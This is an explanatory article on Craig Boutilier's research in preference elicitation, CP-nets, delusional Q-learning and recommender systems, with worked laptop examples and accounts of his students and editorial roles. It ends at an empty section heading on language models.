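# Craig Boutilier's influence on preference elicitation, recommender systems and value learning

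## Who is Craig Boutilier, and what problem did he work on?

Craig Boutilier is a computer scientist at Google who studies how software should decide for people when it knows only part of what they want. This problem arises, for example, in recommender systems (software that chooses which items, such as films or products, to show a user), bidding agents in auctions, and tools that help patients pick medical tests. Value learning, the research on how an AI system can infer the goals it should pursue from what people say, choose or do, starts from the same incomplete knowledge of what people want. Boutilier and his co-authors developed their basic tools for this problem between about 1999 and 2006.

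He started teaching at the University of British Columbia in 1991 and received his doctorate from the University of Toronto in 1992. He returned to Toronto in 1999 and chaired its computer science department from 2004 to 2010. He and Tyler Lu founded the company Granata Decision Systems, where he worked from 2012 until he joined Google in January 2015. These dates come from his own account, *Craig Boutilier's Academic Biography*. His current Google Research profile, *Craig Boutilier*, lists him as Principal Scientist and includes papers from 2026.

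He is a fellow of the Royal Society of Canada and of the two main professional bodies in his field, the ACM and the AAAI. The most useful honour for judging his influence is the 2018 ACM/SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award, because the committee gave reasons. ACM SIGAI (2018) credited him with "seminal contributions" in decision-making under uncertainty, game theory and computational social choice (the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision). It also called him "a pioneer in applying decision-theoretic concepts in novel ways". Preference elicitation and recommender systems appear only in a list of application areas, alongside voting, matching and facility location. The one sentence about his continuing influence on other researchers concerns social choice. The citation is therefore good evidence that his peers rated him highly, but rather weak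 evidence of his influence on recommender systems or value learning.

### Why software has to decide on partial knowledge

Decision theory offers a method for choosing on someone's behalf. It uses a utility function, which is a numerical measure of how much the person values each possible outcome, and the probability of each outcome under each available choice. The best choice is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by those probabilities. The probabilities are often the same for everybody, but utilities differ from person to person, so software that chooses for people must learn them separately for each user.

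Measuring a person's utilities is slow. The usual method is the standard gamble, in which the person chooses between having an outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst one otherwise. The p at which the person cannot choose is the utility of the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, give a medical version, in which a pill cures a condition with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. An interviewer repeats the question with different values of p for each outcome, and their model of prenatal testing had 108 outcomes. People get tired, and many give inconsistent answers even after training. In *Craig Boutilier's Research Interests*, Boutilier calls preference elicitation "a fundamental bottleneck" for software of this kind.

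Preference elicitation means learning enough about a person's utility function, usually by asking questions, to make a good decision for that person. Boutilier's work rests on the observation that this usually requires knowing far less than the whole function. For example, a customer's opinion of four-cylinder luxury sedans doesn't matter if no rental agency has one. Fine distinctions among options don't matter either if another option is already known to be better than all of them. Past a certain point, answering another question is more trouble for the user than the improved decision is worth.

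A little knowledge of a buyer's preferences can be enough to recommend a product. Suppose three laptops have scores for speed and battery life, and a buyer's utility for each is w × speed + (1 − w) × battery. The shop's software has only established that w, the weight on speed, is between 0.3 and 0.9.

| Laptop | Speed | Battery | Utility if w = 0.3 | Utility if w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
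| B | 5 | 6 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 6.9 | 2.7 |

All three laptops tie at w = 0.5. A is best above that and C is best below it, so the software only has to determine whether w is above or below 0.5, not its exact value. The problem is what to recommend before this is determined, and what to ask.

### The Bayesian way: a probability for every utility function

One approach treats the utility function as unknown and keeps a probability distribution over what it might be. Chajewska and colleagues based their distribution on the utility functions that an earlier study had elicited from 51 pregnant women considering prenatal diagnosis. Their program finds the strategy that is best on average over the distribution, asks the new patient a question, updates the distribution using the answer, and repeats. It stops when the expected loss from its current recommendation falls below a preset threshold.

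It picks the question with the highest expected value of information (EVOI), which is how much, on average, the answer improves the decision that follows:

EVOI(q) = Σ Pr(r) · max EU(d | r) − max EU(d)

Here the sum runs over the possible answers r to question q, each maximum runs over the available decisions d, and EU is expected utility. In the laptop example, suppose every weight w between 0.3 and 0.9 is equally likely. With no questions, the best choice is A, with an expected utility of 6.2. If we ask whether w is at least 0.6, the best choice after a yes is A, with an expected utility of 7.25, and after a no it is C, with 5.85. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is 6.55 and the question has an EVOI of 0.35. Asking whether w is at least 0.5 has a higher EVOI, about 0.47, because either answer settles which laptop is best. Chajewska and colleagues proved more generally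 that, when utilities are statistically independent of one another, the most valuable threshold to ask about always lies at a point where two options tie.

In their tests on prenatal diagnosis, with the looser of two stopping thresholds, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale. These results are impressive for a model with 108 outcomes, though the sample of 51 women was small. But the worst single loss was 0.28, and optimising the average does not limit how large one person's loss can be.

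In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) showed that a program that values each question as if it were the last can stop before asking any. His remedy borrows a model from planning. A Markov decision process (MDP) models step-by-step decisions with states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function that specifies how good each action is in each state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the decision maker cannot see the state and acts on a probability distribution over states. Boutilier made the hidden state the user's utility function, which never changes. Questions are actions that carry a small penalty and provide information, perhaps with errors. A recommendation ends the process and yields its expected utility as the reward. A solution to the POMDP is a plan for whole sequences of questions.

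His counterexample has six outcomes arranged in a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes (utility around 0.95 each) and dislikes the other four (around 0.05), but the software has no information about which two. It can choose any of six gambles, each an even chance between two neighbours, or a safe option worth about 0.75. Before any questions, the safe option is clearly the best choice. A single question can at best reveal that one outcome belongs to the favoured pair. That leaves two candidate pairs, and the best gamble is then worth about 0.725, still less than the safe option. So no single question changes the decision, every question has an EVOI of zero, and the one-step program asks nothing. Yet two or three well-chosen questions would identify the pair and lead to a gamble worth 0.95.

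The argument is convincing, but the implementation was much less so, as Boutilier admitted. A utility function can take infinitely many values, which rules out the standard ways of solving a POMDP, and his approximations were so rough that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

### The minimax-regret way: bounds only

Both of these programs need a prior, a starting distribution over utility functions, and it is hard to write down a sensible one for a wide class of users. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, did without. Their software keeps only bounds (this utility lies between these two numbers) and chooses by minimax regret, a rule that picks the option whose worst possible loss, compared with the best option, is smallest. If U is the set of utility functions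 that fit the answers so far, the maximum regret of an option x is

MR(x) = max over u in U, and over rival options x′, of [u(x′) − u(x)]

and the rule takes the x with the smallest MR. One can picture an adversary who waits for the recommendation and then picks, within the bounds, the tastes that make it look worst.

For laptop A, the adversary maximizes regret by setting w to 0.3, where C would have given 6.9 instead of 4.1, a regret of 2.8. The largest regret for B is 3.2 and for C is 5.6, both at a weight of 0.9, where A is the best choice. Minimax regret therefore picks A, because its largest regret is the smallest of the three. A more familiar cautious rule, which takes the option with the best worst case, picks B, because B's utility never drops below 5.1 while A's can fall to 4.1. That rule doesn't compare each option with the alternatives, so it gives up the large gain that A brings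 a buyer who cares about speed.

The software next asks whether w is at least 0.6, the midpoint of the range. If the buyer says yes, A is best for every remaining weight and minimax regret falls to 0. If the answer is no, the maximum regrets are 2.8 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.4 for C, so the software switches to B and can tell the buyer that no other laptop would be better by more than 1.2. The Bayesian program, which treats all the remaining weights as equally likely, would choose C here because it is better on average, though its maximum regret is slightly higher. As before, asking about 0.5 instead would have reduced regret to 0 whatever the answer. The 2006 strategies use midpoints because bounds alone give no reason to think one part of the range is more likely than another, but the paper also suggests using probabilities to choose a better point to ask about.

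Decision theorists have long objected to minimax regret on two grounds. The first is that removing an option the software would not have recommended can change its recommendation. In this example, if laptop A becomes unavailable after the "no", C's maximum regret drops to 0.6 while B's stays at 1.2, so the software recommends C instead of B. Arguably, an option that nobody chooses should not affect the choice between the others. The second objection is that the rule is too pessimistic. Boutilier and colleagues answered that the regret here measures the software's ignorance of the user, which shrinks with every answer. This addresses the second objection better than the first. Both matter only if the software stops asking questions before maximum regret reaches zero, since at zero the recommendation is optimal for every utility function left in the set.

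The paper also argues against relying on averages on practical grounds. A recommendation that is nearly optimal in expectation is "cold comfort" to a user for whom it turns out badly. Procurement clients had complained about this and wanted a guaranteed limit on how much money they might be forgoing. Minimax regret provides that limit, which also caps the expected loss under any probability distribution over the remaining utility functions.

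The largest realistic test of how many questions are needed was a car-rental problem with about 62 billion possible configurations. Initial regret was roughly 18% of the best achievable utility. The most successful strategy asked about the least certain utility parameter of either the current recommendation or the alternative chosen by the adversary. It brought average regret under 2% after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160. A simpler strategy, which halves the widest range of uncertainty about any parameter in the model, has a better theoretical guarantee but did poorly because it wasted questions on cars that do not exist.

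Eighty questions is a lot to ask of someone renting a car, and the method was intended more for high-stakes purchases. The users were also simulated and answered every question correctly. One wrong answer can exclude a person's true utility function from the set, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Boutilier's POMDP, by contrast, allows for mistakes (he set the error rate at 3%). The Bayesian programs give good results on average but need a believable prior. Minimax regret guarantees a maximum loss and needs only bounds, as long as they are correct. Boutilier and his student Kevin Regan later applied minimax regret to MDPs with an uncertain reward function.

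### CP-nets: preferences without numbers

Everything so far represents preferences as numbers, but people seldom talk about their preferences that way. They say they like red wine with meat and white with fish. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) devised a notation for statements like this. The article won the 2009 IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize, according to *Craig Boutilier's Recent Papers*. A CP-net is a diagram of preferences that hold other things being equal and may depend on other choices. Each node represents a feature of the outcome, and arrows run into it from the features that affect the preference. A table at the node ranks the feature's options for each combination of those other features' values.

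Suppose a diner prefers meat to fish, red wine with meat, and white wine with fish. The net has one arrow, from main course to wine. Meat with red beats meat with white, by the wine table. Meat with white beats fish with white, by the main-course table, since the wine is the same. Fish with white beats fish with red, again by the wine table. The diner's three preferences therefore rank all four dinners. Finding the best outcome is also quick in general. The method starts with the features that depend on nothing, gives each its preferred value, and works down the arrows. If the kitchen has run out of meat, the same method gives fish with white. Comparing any two outcomes is much harder, and *CP-nets* includes a proof that the task is NP-complete (no known method is fast in every case) even for some restricted kinds of net.

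The middle step may surprise the diner, though. No one asked whether meat with the wrong wine is better than fish with the right one, but the net implies that it is, because a preference higher up the arrows always outranks one lower down. Someone who cares more about the pairing than the dish would have to make their preference for the main course depend on the wine as well. That creates a loop, which can lead to contradictory preferences, while loop-free nets with strict preferences are always consistent.

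Indifference also causes problems. Suppose the diner does not mind whether dinner is meat or fish and only wants the matching wine, which is surely a common taste. Then meat with red is better than meat with white, which is as good as fish with white, which is better than fish with red, which is as good as meat with red. Meat with red would have to be better than itself, so no ranking fits these preferences. The 2004 article also sets aside risk, so a CP-net cannot express how a person feels about a gamble.

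The most serious gap is in tradeoffs. "More speed is better" and "more battery life is better" form a valid CP-net, but it cannot rank any two of the three laptops, because the faster one always has less battery life. In *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020) use CP-nets to represent legal and social norms. They distinguish this gap from the one that arises when a person has stated no preference about a feature. They regard the first as easier to repair, because the person already has views on every feature and only needs to say how they combine.

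In 2006, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues returned to using numbers to represent preferences in elicitation. Their reason was that a ranking can show that one option might be better than another, but not by how much, so software with only a ranking cannot determine whether its current recommendation is good enough to stop asking questions.

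## Whom did he train, and what did he do as editor and conference chair?

Boutilier's earlier doctoral students mostly worked on planning, and his later ones on preferences. The University of Toronto page *Craig Boutilier's Current and Recent Students*, which he last updated in about 2014, lists ten completed doctorates but omits most of his students from British Columbia. Five of the ten are on planning and learning and were completed between 2000 and 2008. The four on preferences were completed between 2011 and 2014, well after Boutilier and his co-authors had published their main elicitation tools. Nathanael Hyafil's 2007 thesis falls between the two topics, since it is about designing auctions and similar mechanisms in which people reveal only part of what they want. Tianhan Wang also wrote a master's thesis on elicitation with minimax regret as early as 2003.

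| Researcher | Work in Boutilier's group | Post in about 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Dearden | PhD 2000, MDPs for planning and learning | Senior lecturer, Birmingham |
| Bob Price | PhD 2003, learning faster by imitation | Research scientist, Xerox PARC |
| Pascal Poupart | PhD 2005, solving large POMDPs | Associate professor, Waterloo |
| Georgios Chalkiadakis | PhD 2007, learning and coalitions among several agents | Assistant professor, Technical University of Crete |
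| Scott Sanner | PhD 2008, planning with logical descriptions of the world | Senior researcher, NICTA (Australia) |
| Bowen Hui | PhD 2011, software help that adapts to the user | Instructor, British Columbia (Okanagan) |
| Darius Braziunas | PhD 2012, eliciting utility functions | Senior research scientist, Kobo |
| Kevin Regan | PhD 2013, eliciting reward functions | Google |
| Paolo Viappiani | Postdoc 2008–2010, elicitation and recommendation | CNRS researcher, Paris |
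| Laurent Charlin | PhD 2014, matching with partly known preferences | Postdoc, Princeton |
| Tyler Lu | PhD student, group decisions with incomplete preferences | Co-founder, Granata |
| Joel Oren | PhD student, algorithms for social choice | Still studying |
| Joanna Drummond | PhD student, stable matching with partial preferences | Still studying |

Lu, Oren and Drummond had all left the group by the time of *Alumni*, a later, undated University of Toronto list. Lu was then at Google and Drummond at Intel.

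Charlin, whom Rich Zemel co-supervised, also built the Toronto Paper Matching System, which helps conferences assign submissions to suitable reviewers. The system has to work with partial information, because no reviewer can rate a thousand papers. According to Boutilier's page, it is widely used.

In the University of Toronto's *Reinforcement Learning*, Boutilier described the aim of Price's topic as one agent learning to act more quickly by watching a more experienced one. This is less close to value learning than it sounds, because value learning tries to find out what the other agent wants.

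### Exploring by the value of information

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward in an MDP. A widely used algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This is the total reward to expect from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. When an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the program moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards

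r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′.

A program that always takes the best-looking action may never discover a better one. Dearden, Friedman and Russell, in *Bayesian Q-learning* (1998), handled this with the same idea that underlies EVOI. Their program stores a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number. The average gain from learning an action's true value is its value of perfect information (VPI), and the program takes the action with the highest

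E[Q(s, a)] + VPI(s, a)

Suppose action A is certainly worth 10, while B is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12, an average of 8. Learning B's value would gain 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its VPI is 1. Adding that to B's average gives 9, which is less than 10, so the program takes A. If B is instead worth 0 or 16, the average is still 8 but the VPI is 3, and the program tries B because the total is 11. Dearden and colleagues also tested a rule that takes each action with the probability that it is the best one. Under that rule, the program would take B half the time in both cases, because B is equally likely to be better or worse than A.

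Keeping the distributions up to date is difficult because the program receives one reward at a time and has to estimate the rest of the future from its own uncertain values. A simple update treated those estimates almost as facts, so the distributions narrowed too early and the program stopped exploring. A more careful update averages over the possible futures, but it requires numerical integration.

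The careful version did best on two of three small test problems, with ten runs of each. In a maze with 264 states, it collected a reward of about 818 in the first 20,000 steps, against 269 for the best existing method. Over the next 20,000 steps its lead mostly disappeared (1,100 against 1,024 for a much simpler rule). On the smallest problem, an existing method beat it throughout. The convergence proof covers only the simple update, not this version, and only if the program keeps trying every action, which exploration by VPI may not do.

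Dearden was Boutilier's student and wrote several papers with him in the 1990s on exploiting structure in MDPs, which Dearden lists in *Richard's Papers*. Boutilier is not an author of *Bayesian Q-learning*, but he is thanked for comments in its acknowledgements, along with Koller and Parr, who two years later used EVOI in their work on prenatal testing. The value of information goes back to a 1966 article by Ronald Howard, and Stuart Russell had already applied it to search. Russell later became a leading figure in value learning, but *Bayesian Q-learning* does not connect Boutilier's group to that field, because its rewards come from the environment and it does not try to learn anyone's preferences.

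Later work built on the paper, which has 310 citations in Scopus. In *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, Dearden, Friedman and Andre extended its approach to programs that learn a model of their environment. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* (2005) then improved on their one-step estimate by looking further ahead. Boutilier had proposed the same remedy for one-step questioning in 2002, but the similarity in method is not evidence that the 2005 paper borrowed from him.

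### Large POMDPs and a handwashing assistant

Poupart's thesis, *Exploiting Structure to Efficiently Solve Large Scale Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, dealt with structure in POMDPs, where size is a worse problem. Ten yes-or-no facts about a situation give 1,024 possible states, and a POMDP plan must cover every probability distribution over them. Each fact usually depends on only a few others, and a program can use this to avoid listing every combination.

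Poupart and Jesse Hoey applied POMDPs to an assistant that guides people with dementia through washing their hands. Hoey was a postdoc from 2004 to 2006, working jointly in computer science and at the Toronto Rehabilitation Institute. POMDPs suit the task because the software cannot directly observe whether someone has forgotten the next step or is just slow, and has to infer this from what the person does. Unneeded prompts irritate people and make them less independent. The software therefore chooses between prompting now and waiting for more evidence, much as an elicitation program chooses between asking another question and making a recommendation.

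Someone still has to write the reward function, so planning here depends on a judgment about preferences: how much independence is worth compared with clean hands. Regan later applied reward elicitation to assistive technology, among other areas.

### "Delusional" Q-learning

Lu and Boutilier continued to work together at Google. In *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018), they and Schuurmans identified a fault in Q-learning. The paper was one of four to share the top award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Synced's *NeurIPS 2018 Opens; Best Papers Announced* (2018).

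The fault appears when a problem has too many states to store a number for each, so the program computes its Q-values from a formula with a limited set of adjustable weights, such as a neural network. Some combinations of actions are then impossible, because no setting of the weights makes all of them look best at once. The standard update picks the best-looking action at each next state separately, so it can base an estimate on a combination that the program could never carry out. Lu and colleagues call this delusional bias.

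Their example has four states in a row. "Go" moves to the next state, and in state 4 it ends the run with a reward of 2. "Stop" ends the run with nothing, except in state 1, where it earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of a jump to state 4. Going all the way would earn 2. But the program has only two weights, x and y, and must estimate everything from them:

| State | Estimated value of "stop" | Estimated value of "go" |
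|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | 0.8x |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8x |
| 3 | 0 | −x |
| 4 | y | −x |

The program can go on from state 2 only if x is above zero and from state 3 only if x is below zero, so it can't do both. The best it can do is stop in state 1 and go in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average. The weights x = −2 and y = 0.5 produce this behaviour.

Q-learning does not find them. While x is negative, going looks good in state 3, so the update raises the estimate for going in state 2. That estimate is 0.8x, so raising it pushes x up towards zero, which removes the reason for raising it. When the program picks actions at random half the time during training, the weights settle near x = −0.235 and y = 0.279. Stopping then looks better than going in state 4, so the program never collects the 2 and earns only 0.3. More training data would not help, because the update itself causes the error.

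To fix this, the program stores several values for each state and action, each with the set of weights for which it holds. Whenever it combines values, it discards combinations that no weights could produce. At the end it chooses the set with the highest value from the starting state. Lu and colleagues proved that this finds the best behaviour the formula can express. In their tests on small grid worlds, standard methods earned nothing in 19 of 20 trials, while the new method came close to the best possible result.

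The guarantee holds only for a version that stores a table entry for every state, a serious limitation because people use approximation to avoid such tables. For neural networks, even checking whether a set of choices is possible is NP-hard. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer praised the paper but thought the algorithm too complex for immediate use on interesting problems.

*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up whose authors include Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, replaced the exact check with a penalty on weights that contradict the program's earlier choices. The team retrained only the last layer of networks that had already learned to play 59 Atari games. Scores rose by 189% on average, but a few very large gains inflate that figure (in Venture, the score was 35 times higher). The method also benefited from developing 16 candidate networks at once, so the fairer comparison is with a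 baseline that had 16 candidates but no penalty. Compared with that baseline, the penalty raised scores by at least 10% in 16 games and by less in 19, made almost no difference in another 16, and lowered scores by more than 1% in 8. Delusional bias therefore probably does occur in practice, but correcting it made only a modest difference in most of these games.

### Editing the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*

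Boutilier was editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), which has been free online since 1993 and published the CP-nets article. The *Volume 41 MastHead* and *Volume 44 MastHead* list him as associate editor-in-chief, and the *Volume 49 MastHead* and *Volume 50 MastHead* list him as editor-in-chief. JAIR's history says that the associate editor-in-chief goes on to serve two years as editor-in-chief. Boutilier's predecessor, Shlomo Zilberstein, served in 2011 and 2012, which puts Boutilier's term in 2013 and 2014. The volume 50 masthead fits these dates because it includes Sven Seuken, who joined the board in July 2014 according to the University of Zurich's *Sven Seuken has joined the editorial board*.

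An editor-in-chief can influence the direction of a journal. At the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR), Edith Elkind, who now shares the post with two others, rejects some submissions outright, sends the rest to associate editors and helps recruit those editors, according to Northwestern University's *Elkind Reflects on Her Role as JAIR Editor-in-Chief*. If Boutilier used the position to promote preference research, it might be visible in the choice of editors.

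The editorial board shows some sign of this. Three former members of his group (Chalkiadakis, Sanner and Viappiani) were on the board for volume 49. That board also included Nicolas Maudet, Patrice Perny and Lirong Xia, who work on preferences or voting and were not on the board for volume 44. By volume 50, Felix Brandt, a social choice researcher, had become an associate editor.

But preference researchers held senior posts at the journal before Boutilier arrived. Jérôme Lang and Ronen Brafman were associate editors in the *Volume 37 MastHead*, and Carmel Domshlak had joined them by the *Volume 38 MastHead*. Brafman and Domshlak are co-authors of the CP-nets article. Poupart was also on the board by volume 38. Three former colleagues is also not many on a board of nearly 90 people, and two of them, Sanner and Viappiani, had left by volume 50, while Boutilier was still in charge. They had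 first appeared in volume 41, when he was associate editor-in-chief, so he may well have invited them. Their departure looks like the ordinary end of a three-year term. Seuken was given a term of that length, as was Chalkiadakis, according to the Technical University of Crete.

A masthead shows who held a post and roughly when, but not who invited them, which papers they handled or whether the journal accepted more work on preferences as a result. A better test of the last point would be to sort JAIR's papers by topic and compare his term with the years before and after. This is feasible because JAIR published only 61 papers in 2013 and 68 in 2014, by ML Anthology's count.

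It is also hard to credit Boutilier with a change of policy. The most visible new feature is an award track, which publishes extended versions of prize-winning conference papers. The track had an editor in volume 49 but not in volume 44, so it could have begun during his term or at the end of Zilberstein's. JAIR's page on the track does not name a founder.

### Chairing IJCAI-09

Boutilier was program chair of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to his own biography. His University of Toronto page on professional service also lists him as a member of the AAAI's executive council from 2000 to 2003 and an IJCAI trustee from 2007 to 2011. He co-edited two special issues of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, one on multi-agent systems (1997) and one on planning with incomplete information (2003).

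Boutilier's largest editorial or conference role was program chair of the 2009 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI-09). In IJCAI's *Preface* (2009), he reported that the conference accepted 331 of 1,291 submissions (25.6%). Three committee members reviewed each paper. Authors could then respond to the preliminary reviews, for example to correct a misunderstanding, though Boutilier did not present this stage as an innovation. A senior member then led the discussion and made a recommendation, and the area chairs met in person to make the final decisions. The process involved 22 area chairs, 91 senior members and more than 600 reviewers.

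*Learning Conditional Preference Networks with Queries*, by Frédéric Koriche and Bruno Zanuttini, was one of the two distinguished papers. It is about learning a person's CP-net by asking questions. The *Proceedings of the Twenty-First International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009) contains at least a dozen other papers with "preference" or "preferences" in the title.

None of this shows that Boutilier favored preference research as program chair. The area chairs decided which papers to accept, he did not say who picked the distinguished papers, and without a count from earlier conferences we can't tell whether the number of preference papers was unusual. The award is more useful as evidence of the influence of CP-nets, a notation he helped invent. Koriche and Zanuttini built on CP-nets and named them in their paper's title, though neither appears on Boutilier's list of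 students.

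## How did his work enter recommender systems?

Most large recommender systems ask their users few questions. They rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from what that person and many others have already played, bought or rated. In Boutilier's methods, the software asks users questions instead. In 2003 he, Richard Zemel and Benjamin Marlin published a way to combine the two approaches, in which a collaborative filter picks items for the user to rate.

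A later series of papers on choosing which questions to ask connects his Toronto group's work to a Google product. Boutilier is an author of each one, so the series shows him developing his own methods at a new employer, not other people adopting them.

### UTPref and the student rental market

Boutilier and his doctoral student Darius Braziunas built UTPref to help students find a place to rent. The system kept an incomplete model of each student's utility function and used minimax regret both to recommend flats and to choose its next question.

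The features of a flat interact. Parking may matter a lot to a student who lives far from campus and not at all to one who lives next door. UTPref therefore used a generalized additive model, in which utility is a sum of small tables, each covering a few features that interact. As with large POMDPs, this avoids listing every combination. For ten yes-or-no features, five tables of three features each need only 40 numbers. A feature can appear in more than one table, which makes questions harder to design, because a number in one table has no definite meaning until the overlapping tables are fixed too. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012, first presented in 2007), Braziunas and Boutilier worked out which questions do have a definite meaning and used the small tables to keep the regret calculation manageable.

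The car-rental tests of 2006 had used simulated customers. The 2010 study of UTPref had 40 real users, and tested whether they understood and accepted minimax regret as well as whether it helped them find good flats. Renting a flat suited the method because a flat has a short list of known features and a student rents only one. Songs and films are harder because there are millions of them and the catalogue often doesn't list the qualities people care about.

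### The best set to show is the best set to ask about

An online shop usually shows several products at once. The customer should find something good among them, and the shop can learn about the customer's preferences from which one they pick. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved that under fairly general conditions, the best set to recommend is also the best set for learning the customer's preferences. Under those conditions, the shop doesn't have to choose between a safe selection that might reveal little and an informative one that might contain products few people want.

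Suppose the shop in the laptop example can show two of the three laptops, and every weight on speed between 0.3 and 0.9 is equally likely. A pair's value as a recommendation is the average utility of the laptop the buyer picks from it. Its value as a question is the average utility of the best laptop the shop could recommend after seeing the pick, which may be the one it did not show.

| Pair shown | Value as a recommendation | Value as a question |
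|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.47 | 6.67 |
| A and C | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| B and C | 5.60 | 6.67 |

The pairs are equally good as questions, because all three laptops tie at a weight of 0.5, so the buyer's choice from any pair reveals which side of 0.5 their weight is on. But the pairs are not equally good as recommendations. A shop that showed the two laptops with the highest expected utility would choose A (6.2) and B (5.4). A and C make a better pair, even though C has the lowest expected utility (4.8), because C suits exactly the buyers whom A does not.

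To see why this works in general, start from any question set Q and replace each item with the best recommendation for a user who picks it. With A and B, this replaces B with C, because a buyer who prefers B to A has a weight below 0.5 and would like C even more. Call the new set T(Q). As a recommendation, T(Q) is worth at least as much as Q was as a question, because users could always take the item that replaced their earlier pick, and a free choice can only do better. Also, any set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a recommendation, because the shop can always just recommend what the user picked. So if S is the best recommendation set,

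question value of S ≥ recommendation value of S ≥ recommendation value of T(Q) ≥ question value of Q

and no question set of the same size beats S.

The result covers only questions like "which of these do you prefer?", and it assumes that users always pick the item they prefer. If they pick each wrong item with a small fixed probability, the result still holds for sets of up to the given size. Under the more realistic logistic model, mistakes are more likely between items of similar utility, and the best recommendation set is only close to the best question. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, describe the gap as surprisingly small in practice. They had also proved a version for minimax regret, but it doesn't account for mistakes.

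"Best" here refers only to the next question, so the method still has the weakness Boutilier pointed out in 2002, which is that sometimes no single question helps but two or three together would.

In practice, a shop doesn't need separate phases for asking and recommending, and the customer can stop whenever something appeals. The computation is also much faster. With 506 products, an exact search took two weeks to find the best question and two days to find the best recommendation set. Query iteration, which repeats the replacement step from the proof until the set stops changing, took 0.05 seconds. Depending on where it starts, it can stop at a set that is not the best.

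### From hundreds of items to millions

A catalogue of a million items contains about 500 billion pairs that a system could ask a user to compare, and evaluating just one pair requires searching the whole catalogue for the best items to recommend after the user answers. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem at Google in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*. Boutilier is one of the four authors, and they describe the 2010 paper as their most direct predecessor.

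They describe each item by a list of numbers, which can be catalogue features or an embedding (a description that a collaborative filter learns from people's behaviour). A user is a list of weights on those numbers, and utility is the weighted sum. The program draws m possible users u from its current belief and looks for the question items x and follow-up recommendations y that maximize

Σᵢ yᵢ · [(1/m) Σⱼ uⱼ · Pr(user j picks xᵢ)]

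Under the logistic model, a small change in x or y changes this total smoothly, so the program can improve all of them a little at a time by following the slope, without checking every pair. Engineers train neural networks in much the same way. The program may pass through points that match no real item, such as the point midway between two films. It treats these as hypothetical items and swaps each for the nearest real item at the end.

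In their experiments, this method performed about as well as the best methods that search among real items, and it scaled to large catalogues. It can also produce questions that mention only a few features. These are easier to answer over a voice interface than a comparison of two complete products.

All of this depends on an explicit probability model of what users like and how they answer, and a poor model gives every question the wrong value. *Model-Free Preference Elicitation* (2024), by Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, presents versions of EVOI that don't need such a model. Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon, a co-author, had been writing with Boutilier about preferences in auctions since 2004.

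### New listeners on YouTube Music

The clearest commercial use is the page of artists that YouTube Music shows new users, which Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) describe in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*. Users scroll, select artists they like, skip the others and can press "Done" at any point. The software chooses further artists based on the earlier selections and skips. It asks about artists rather than single tracks because questions about tracks would cover too little of the catalogue before users lost patience.

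According to the paper, the deployed methods use "information gain/value" to select artists, and balance covering many styles against exploring a few in depth. This is good evidence that ideas from Boutilier's university work reached a large consumer service. It is less clear how much of EVOI the deployed methods retain, because information gain measures how much the software learns about the user, whether or not that improves the recommendations.

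Most of the paper is about testing. People join a service only once, so a bad experiment on a new user leaves no second chance. The team built simulated users so that it could run fewer live experiments.

The team began with people who had gone through an earlier version of the process and then kept using the service. They used the artists each person played most in their first weeks as a proxy for that person's true tastes. A neural network learned to generate realistic lists of favourite artists, one artist at a time, from details such as the user's location and device. A second model predicted, for each artist on the page, whether the simulated user would select it and whether they would quit. The team trained these models on data from several question-choosing methods so that they would still behave sensibly with a new method. They also connected the simulated users to the production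 software, because other parts of the service affect what people see.

Hsu and colleagues report that the simulations reliably predicted how new methods would perform on key measures after launch. However, what people play in their first weeks is an imperfect stand-in for their true tastes, because it depends partly on what the service recommends, which in turn depends on the artists they selected. Hsu and colleagues expect this effect to shrink over a longer period. The data also leave out people who soon gave up on the service, some of whom may have left because of a bad set of questions.

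These simulations cover listeners but not musicians. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), Boutilier, Martin Mladenov and Guy Tennenholtz argue for modelling users and content providers together. A musician who gets too few listeners may stop releasing music, so giving each user the best match today can leave everyone with less to choose from later. Boutilier is also fifth of 22 co-authors on *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2023), led by Jonathan Stray. He took part in the discussion, but the author list doesn't show which ideas were his.

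### Conversations with language models

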